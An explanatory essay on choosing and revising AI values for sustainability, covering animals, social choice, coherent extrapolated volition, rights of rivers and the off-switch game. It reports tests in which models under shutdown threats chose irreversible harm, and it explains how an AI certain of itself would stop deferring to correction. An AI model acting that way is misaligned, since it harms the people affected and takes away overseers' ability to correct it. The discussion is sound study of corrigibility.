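A hypothetical island has 10,000 rats and 2,000 pairs of a seabird that nests nowhere else. The rats eat so many chicks that the seabird will be extinct in 20 years. Poison would kill all the rats by internal bleeding over several days, and the birds would recover. An AI has to decide whether to use the poison.

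| View | What it counts here | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred | What people need or enjoy | Drop it if enough people want the birds to justify the cost |
| Sentientist | How well rats, birds and their prey live | Depends on whether wild lives are worth living |
| Moret's SCEV | The extrapolated wishes of animals alive now | Look for a way that spares the rats |
| Ecocentric | The survival of species and ecosystems | Drop it |
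| Korecki's biospheric ethics | The biosphere's cycles and future possibilities | Probably drop it |
| Gaffney and colleagues' Earth alignment | Planetary stability, for people's benefit | Drop it, though one species hardly affects the planet |

The sentientist answer is not obvious. Wild rats rarely live much longer than a year, so about 10,000 will die on the island every year anyway, many from hunger, cold or disease. Someone who mainly wants fewer painful deaths has a reason to accept 10,000 now to prevent 200,000 over the next 20 years, but someone who thinks a rat's short life is usually worth living will see eradication as the loss of 10,000 such lives every year, for ever. More seabirds will also eat more fish, which may be able to suffer. The animal rights activist Rob Puddicombe did not rely on such totals when he opposed poisoning the rats on a Californian island. Maclean's quotes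 his argument that species go extinct all the time, but "These animals are here and alive now."

Sandler and Palmer (2025) note in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering* that conservation has historically focused on species and ecological systems, not on individual animals. Island Conservation's *Embracing the Ethics of Conservation* accepts a duty to minimise the suffering of invasive animals, but argues that most islands have virtually no non-lethal alternative. Killing rats to protect a seabird species, even as gently as possible, still puts the species above the rats' lives.

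Better technology might reduce the conflict. *Gene Drives and Island Rodent Eradications* (Palmer and Rohwer, 2025) compares poison with *gene drives*, genetic changes that spread through a population and could, for instance, leave it without females. The rats would die out without anyone poisoning them. A sentientist who objects to the killing might accept this, though one who thinks rats' lives go well would still regret the rats that are never born.

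Palmer and Rohwer also question the ecocentric case for eradication. They argue that on Gough Island in the South Atlantic, the introduced mice are a significant reservoir of biodiversity, as are the seabirds. Killing the mice may still be right, but it can destroy some of what conservationists want to protect. An ecocentric AI would have to decide whether mice that people brought by accident ever come to belong on the island and, if so, after how many centuries.

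New Zealand's predator-free programme shows how human preferences can settle such questions. It aims to eliminate three species of rat, stoats and possums, all of which people introduced. Cats kill native birds too, but as BioHeritage (2019) explained, the programme at first excluded them because people valued them as companions and a separate plan covered them. In November 2025, the government announced it would add feral cats to the targets, but not pet cats, although both kill birds.

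### Who draws the wider boundary?

Developers can probably train a model to care more about nonhumans, at least in its answers. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that a small number of synthetic documents made a model more compassionate towards animals without harming its abilities. Compassion for animals and for humans seemed to strengthen each other.

Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, trained a model on about 560 documents to look for outcomes that are good for humans, the biosphere and the AI itself. They tested it on decisions where it could cause irreversible harm for a short-term gain, and increased the pressure on it, for example by threatening to shut it down. On average across six levels of pressure, the original model chose the harmful option about 25% of the time, and three trained versions chose it between 0.4% and 9% of the time. When a prompt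 told the models to use environmental language but follow the business numbers, the original model chose the harmful option 97% of the time and the most robust trained version 7%. The most heavily trained version was the least robust of the three.

These scenarios always include an option that is good all round, so they don't show what the models would do about the rats. Northen and Wang also chose to include the AI's continued capability among the things to protect, which most conservationists would not have thought of. In an additional set of scenarios, they ruled out any option that trades humans away "for nature", a sensible precaution that also reflects a human judgement.

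*Positive Alignment* (2026) holds that developers must weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of animals. People would still choose the measure, but a wider goal can change how much of it depends on facts. If a developer decides to protect every animal that can feel pain, whether a rat qualifies is a question of fact, though a hard one. Whether an island's ecosystem is healthy depends more on what somebody thinks the island should be like. But even the developer who protects animals that feel pain needs values to decide how much pain in a rat outweighs the loss of a species.

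Supporters of a wider goal can reply that it doesn't matter much who draws the boundary if they draw it in a better place. Moret imagines a version of CEV that extrapolates only the wishes of men. Its designers could say that men who thought long enough would come to care about women as much as themselves, so women need not be included directly. Few people would accept this, because the men might not come to care enough, and women would be harmed if they didn't. Yudkowsky and Russell have similarly said that human preferences already include concern for animals, or would on reflection. Moret thinks the risk is greater for animals, because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and already run factory farms.

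Widening the goal can be worthwhile even if humans remain in charge of it. A goal written by men that included women would have been much better than one that left women out, even though men still wrote it. Leaving animals out is also a human choice, so developers can't stay neutral by leaving the goal as it is.

The comparison doesn't hold when the designers make a mistake. If an AI misread women's wishes, women could say so and argue with the people who built it. A squirrel might show distress, but it couldn't explain what the AI had got wrong about its extrapolated wishes. People would have to notice the mistake and care enough to correct it.

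## Who should set the measure, and how can it stay open to correction?

Even if there are truths about what should last, developers can only build into an AI what somebody believes about them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) concludes that the hard part of choosing values for AI is political rather than metaphysical. Someone who discovered the true morality probably still couldn't persuade everyone by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful AI would mean imposing it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore asks what would be a fair procedure for choosing among people's beliefs.

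His question assumes that people are free and equal, which is itself a moral belief. But far more people share that belief than agree about what an owl is worth, so it is a sensible place to start.

### Three ways to choose fairly

One procedure is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons. The political philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an *overlapping consensus*. One villager may oppose clearing a hillside because God made it and another because she lives below it, but both can support the same rule. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising basis for such a consensus worldwide. Rights to health and water could stop a sawmill from poisoning a river, but they would do little to protect the beetles, because only humans have these rights.

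People can also agree on words without agreeing on what they mean. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that converge on principles such as fairness and responsibility but differ on what the principles mean and how to apply them. People who agreed to make AI "sustainable" would probably still disagree about what the word means, as the council officers Connelly interviewed did.

Another procedure, also from Rawls, is to work out what people would choose from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either the sawmill's owner or a person living downstream has a reason to be fair to both. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want AI to be safe, and more tentatively suggests that they would want it to be under human control and to benefit the world's worst-off people first.

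For sustainability, the result depends on what else the veil hides. In Owe and Baum's argument for equality across time, it hides when people will be born. If it also hides whether they will be born human, they have a reason to worry about factory farms too. Whoever designs the veil therefore settles much of the argument about the owls in advance.

The remaining procedure is to add up people's views. Suppose three villagers rank three uses of a forest. Ana wants timber, then mixed use, then a wild reserve. Ben wants mixed use, then the reserve, then timber. Cleo wants the reserve, then timber, then mixed use, which she thinks does both jobs badly. Two of the three prefer timber to mixed use, two prefer mixed use to the reserve, and two prefer the reserve to timber. If they vote on two options and the winner then faces the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes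 decides what happens to the forest.

This is Condorcet's paradox, from 1785. It is one reason Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that society has no single view for an AI to find. Designers must settle *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how to find out those views) and *aggregation* (how to combine them). Moret took from Baum the point that designers can't leave these choices to the AI. Democracies face the same problem. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

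Measurement can matter as much as standing. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which people discounted the future at rates from −6% a year to infinity. The studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but he attributes much of the spread to their methods. At −6%, a loss in a hundred years counts nearly 500 times as much as the same loss today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, from Baum's institute, GCRI, adds that people can manipulate standing, measurement and aggregation. For instance, a logging company might press for a survey that shows people photographs of forests instead of lists of species.

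The training method may also favour some values over others. Gabriel expects systems that learn by maximising a reward to be easier to align with moral theories that maximise something than with theories based on rights or on having enough. This would be a problem for sustainability, which often means having enough for a very long time.

### Whose wishes would the AI extrapolate?

Adding up people's views includes their mistakes in the result. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that Moret extended to animals, would correct those mistakes before adding up the views. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A respects his decision but doesn't give him what he wants. Similarly, a villager might vote for a plantation only because she wrongly believes it will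 hold the soil better than the old wood.

The AI would model people as if they knew more, had more time to think, and "had grown up farther together", and it would act where the resulting wishes agree. A strong and consistent wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60%, unlike in a simple majority vote.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. A warning against felling the last old wood would then need fewer supporters than a plan to plant a particular kind of forest. By the time he finished the essay, though, he doubted that these rules belonged in the first version of the system.

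This approach is attractive for sustainability because nobody has to get the measure right at the start. Yudkowsky complains that people who propose a few great moral principles for AI never ask what happens if the principles are wrong. He wants the AI to work out now which accepted practices will horrify people later, as slavery does today, and he mentions caging chimpanzees as a possible example.

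But the chimpanzees themselves get no say. The extrapolation starts from humans, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* specifies humans who currently exist. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated majority decide later whether to include chimpanzees, but no chimpanzee's wishes would count in that decision. People who will be born in 2150 are in much the same position, including in Moret's version, and Gabriel expects living people to care less about people in the more distant future.

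Yudkowsky starts from all living humans because he thinks programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that an extrapolated 80% might vote to exclude the other 20%. The programmers could refuse to start the system, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and switch the system off, but he would not let them steer it.

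The judge would have a hard job. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an online essay about rules for superintelligent AI, warns that people today might not endorse the extrapolated values. Yudkowsky expects the future to shock us, just as most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future.

But careful reflection can also lead to terrible conclusions. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. A judge horrified by the AI's plans couldn't tell from the horror alone whether the AI had made moral progress or a mistake.

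### One forest and three moral views

Nobody can build CEV today, and people managing a forest this year have to act while unsure which moral view is right. One way to handle this *moral uncertainty* is to treat it like uncertainty about the weather. The decision-maker gives each view a *credence*, the probability that it is correct, and scores each option under each view. They then multiply each score by the credence for that view and add up the results to get a total for each option.

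| Use of the forest | Human-centred (credence 0.5) | Sentientist (0.3) | Ecocentric (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber forest | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6.1 |
| Wild reserve | 2 | 6 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Mixed use | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6.4 |

Mixed use wins because it is tolerable under every view, although it is not the best option under any of them. Someone who followed only the most probable view would choose timber and ignore a 50% chance of being wrong.

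The result depends on how the scales compare. If the human-centred scores were twice as high (20, 4 and 14), timber would win with 11.1, against 9.9 for mixed use and 5.8 for the reserve, even though the forest, the credences and each view's ranking would be unchanged. Raising the human-centred scores by a little over a fifth would put timber ahead, and cutting them to a third would put the reserve ahead. A forest survey cannot establish that a point on the human-centred scale matters as much as a point on the ecocentric one.

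One could ignore the scores and give each view votes in proportion to its credence, but here every pair of options would tie. The human-centred view has half the votes, and the sentientist and ecocentric views, which share the other half, both rank the options in the opposite order.

Another method stretches each view's scores to run from 0 to 1. Mixed use then gets about 0.65, and the others get 0.5 each. But this assumes that the choice of what to do with this forest matters equally under every view. The sentientist scores ran only from 3 to 6, perhaps because animals suffer in wild woods too. So choosing how to compare the scales is a value judgement, as is choosing the credences.

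An ecologist with credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would choose the reserve on the original scores, because it averages 7.2 against 6.4 for mixed use. Gabriel points out that this method doesn't help people with different credences convince one another. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish combining moral considerations from combining different people's views. The 0.5 in the table could be one forester's confidence in the human-centred view or the share of a village that holds it. A forester can reasonably balance her own doubts, but villagers on the losing side may want a say in the decision or some woodland of their own.

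If Ana, Ben and Cleo each managed a third of the forest, they would not need a single ranking. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that liberal societies let people with different values live together partly by giving each of them control over some space. He imagines a kind, law-abiding group who spend their own money on making paperclips, and thinks their neighbours should mostly leave them alone. But rivers and beetles cross property lines, and Carlsmith also asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory, which most systems of ownership ignore.

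### Speaking for a river

Animals, rivers and people not yet born can't vote or own woodland, so Baum thinks someone would have to speak for them. Governments have already tried this with nature. Morris and Peng, in *Beyond Human Values*, compare several attempts and conclude that a declaration of rights achieves little unless institutions can act on it.

In 2017, New Zealand's parliament declared the Whanganui River a legal person. It also created Te Pou Tupua, an office of two people who are legally required to speak for the river in court cases and planning decisions. When the port of Whanganui applied to dredge in 2025, the authorities had to take the river's legal standing into account. They still approved the work, so the guardians don't have a veto, and it is hard to tell how much difference they made.

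Also in 2017, a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. The guardians it appointed were serving officials from the administration that had failed for decades to control the rivers' pollution. The Supreme Court suspended the order four months later because of concerns about liability, jurisdiction and practicality.

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature rights to exist and regenerate, and lets any person or community go to court on its behalf. Courts heard at least twelve cases on these rights between 2008 and 2016, which is not many for a country that exports oil, and upheld the rights in nine. Because anyone can sue, nature doesn't depend on a single guardian, but whoever sues still has to decide what is good for it.

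The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that destroy the ozone layer, relies on scientists instead of guardians. Independent panels review atmospheric data, and governments have used their findings to tighten the limits. Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty gave governments a strong reason to join. Concentrations of the main ozone-destroying gases have since fallen. Countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity, by contrast, had fully met none of their twenty targets by 2020. Morris and Peng blame vague wording and weak enforcement.

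The ozone treaty is a weak test of representing nature, though, because a thinner ozone layer also harms people. Scientists could also measure the ozone and link its loss to particular chemicals, whereas no instrument can measure how much dredging of a river is acceptable.

Morris and Peng want developers to train AI on both human preferences and evidence about what the planet needs, including data on the planetary boundaries and Indigenous peoples' knowledge of their land. They admit that combining carbon, extinctions and fresh water into one training signal requires value judgements. The Indian case suggests that the people whose conduct those judgements are meant to restrain shouldn't be the ones making them. Morris and Peng similarly complain that Anthropic writes and enforces its models' constitution itself and gives outsiders no formal way to contest it.

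A guardian for the people of 2126 would have an even harder job than Te Pou Tupua, who can at least inspect the river. But those people will almost certainly want clean water and fertile soil, whether or not they value beetles.

### An AI that asks before it fells

However people choose a measure, an AI could treat it as provisional. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed machines that try to achieve what a person wants without being certain what that is. Their 2017 paper *The Off-Switch Game* explains why such a machine could have a reason to let people stop it.

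Suppose an AI thinks there is a 60% chance that felling a group of trees is worth 10 points to the forester, and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Felling them without asking is worth 2 points on average (6 − 4), and doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI asks first and the forester knows what she wants, it gains 10 points in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 6. Asking is its best option, and disabling the off switch would make things worse by the AI's own standard.

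In general, if *U* is the unknown value of an action, asking is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average over the possibilities. This is never less than the value of acting at once or of doing nothing. But the advantage disappears if the AI is already certain, and it shrinks if the forester makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, asking is worth only 2 points, the same as felling at once. If she was wrong more than 1% of the time, an AI that was 99% sure she wanted the trees felled would do better, by its own estimate, to stop asking. If its confidence was misplaced, it would stop asking when she most needed to correct it.

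Deferring in this way is also open to a moral objection, because it keeps human partiality in place for as long as the people in charge are partial. The AI is uncertain about what the forester wants, but not about whether she ought to want it. If she doesn't care about beetles, she will approve the felling, and the AI will correctly learn that beetles don't matter to her.

If a forester learns more about beetles and changes her mind about their value, an AI that still defers to her will change what it does, whereas one fixed on her old preferences will keep felling trees. An AI that overruled her for the beetles' sake would need to be right about what beetles are worth, and she would have no way to stop it if it was wrong.

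Developers can also reduce the partiality by changing whom the AI asks. They could require it to get permission from an independent guardian as well as the forester before felling an old wood. The AI could first tell both what lives there, although its choice of what to mention might sway them.

### The measures of 1713 and 1987

Deference is useful only if people keep correcting the measure, and the flaws in past measures give them good reason to. A machine fixed on Carlowitz's 1713 measure might have kept Saxony supplied with wood, but it would have had no reason to leave hollow trees standing for owls. A machine fixed on the Brundtland definition of 1987 would have been much better, because it would have looked after the poor and later generations. But it would have valued the Whanganui River only for meeting human needs, and in 2017 New Zealand recognised the river as a legal person.

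Both measures came from people who were trying hard to think ahead. It is very unlikely that people got everything right just as they began to build advanced AI. Gabriel similarly warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be doing the same.

Some of these corrections drew on old ideas. Whanganui Māori had regarded the river as an ancestor long before 1987, and parliament later adopted their view. A measure can need correcting because people have learned something since it was written, or because its writers never asked everyone it affected.

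One might object that later measures aren't always better. A government short of money could revise its measure of sustainability to allow clear-cutting. We also judge the changes since 1713 by our own values, so they look like progress to us. Saxony's mine administrators might have thought people had forgotten what forests were for.

Any measure probably contains mistakes that the people who set it can't see. That is enough reason to keep it open to revision, even if later people are no wiser. If people can revise the measure, they may correct those mistakes, but a machine that resists revision prevents them from doing so.

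This reasoning also supports some limits on what people may do under the current measure. A government can quickly restore a logging limit, but it can't bring back an extinct beetle, and a 300-year-old oak takes 300 years to replace. Later generations can correct a mistake about old woods only if some old woods are left. So it makes sense to let managers change a catch limit whenever a new survey comes in, much as governments have tightened the Montreal Protocol's limits since 1987. It also makes sense to make it much harder for anyone to destroy the last of a species or habitat.

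Keeping every option open would require giving up too much. A village that is forbidden to cut down any old tree might have to go without a clinic, and changing the rule later won't help the people who die for lack of one. Somebody therefore has to decide which irreversible losses to forbid, and people need a way to challenge that decision too.
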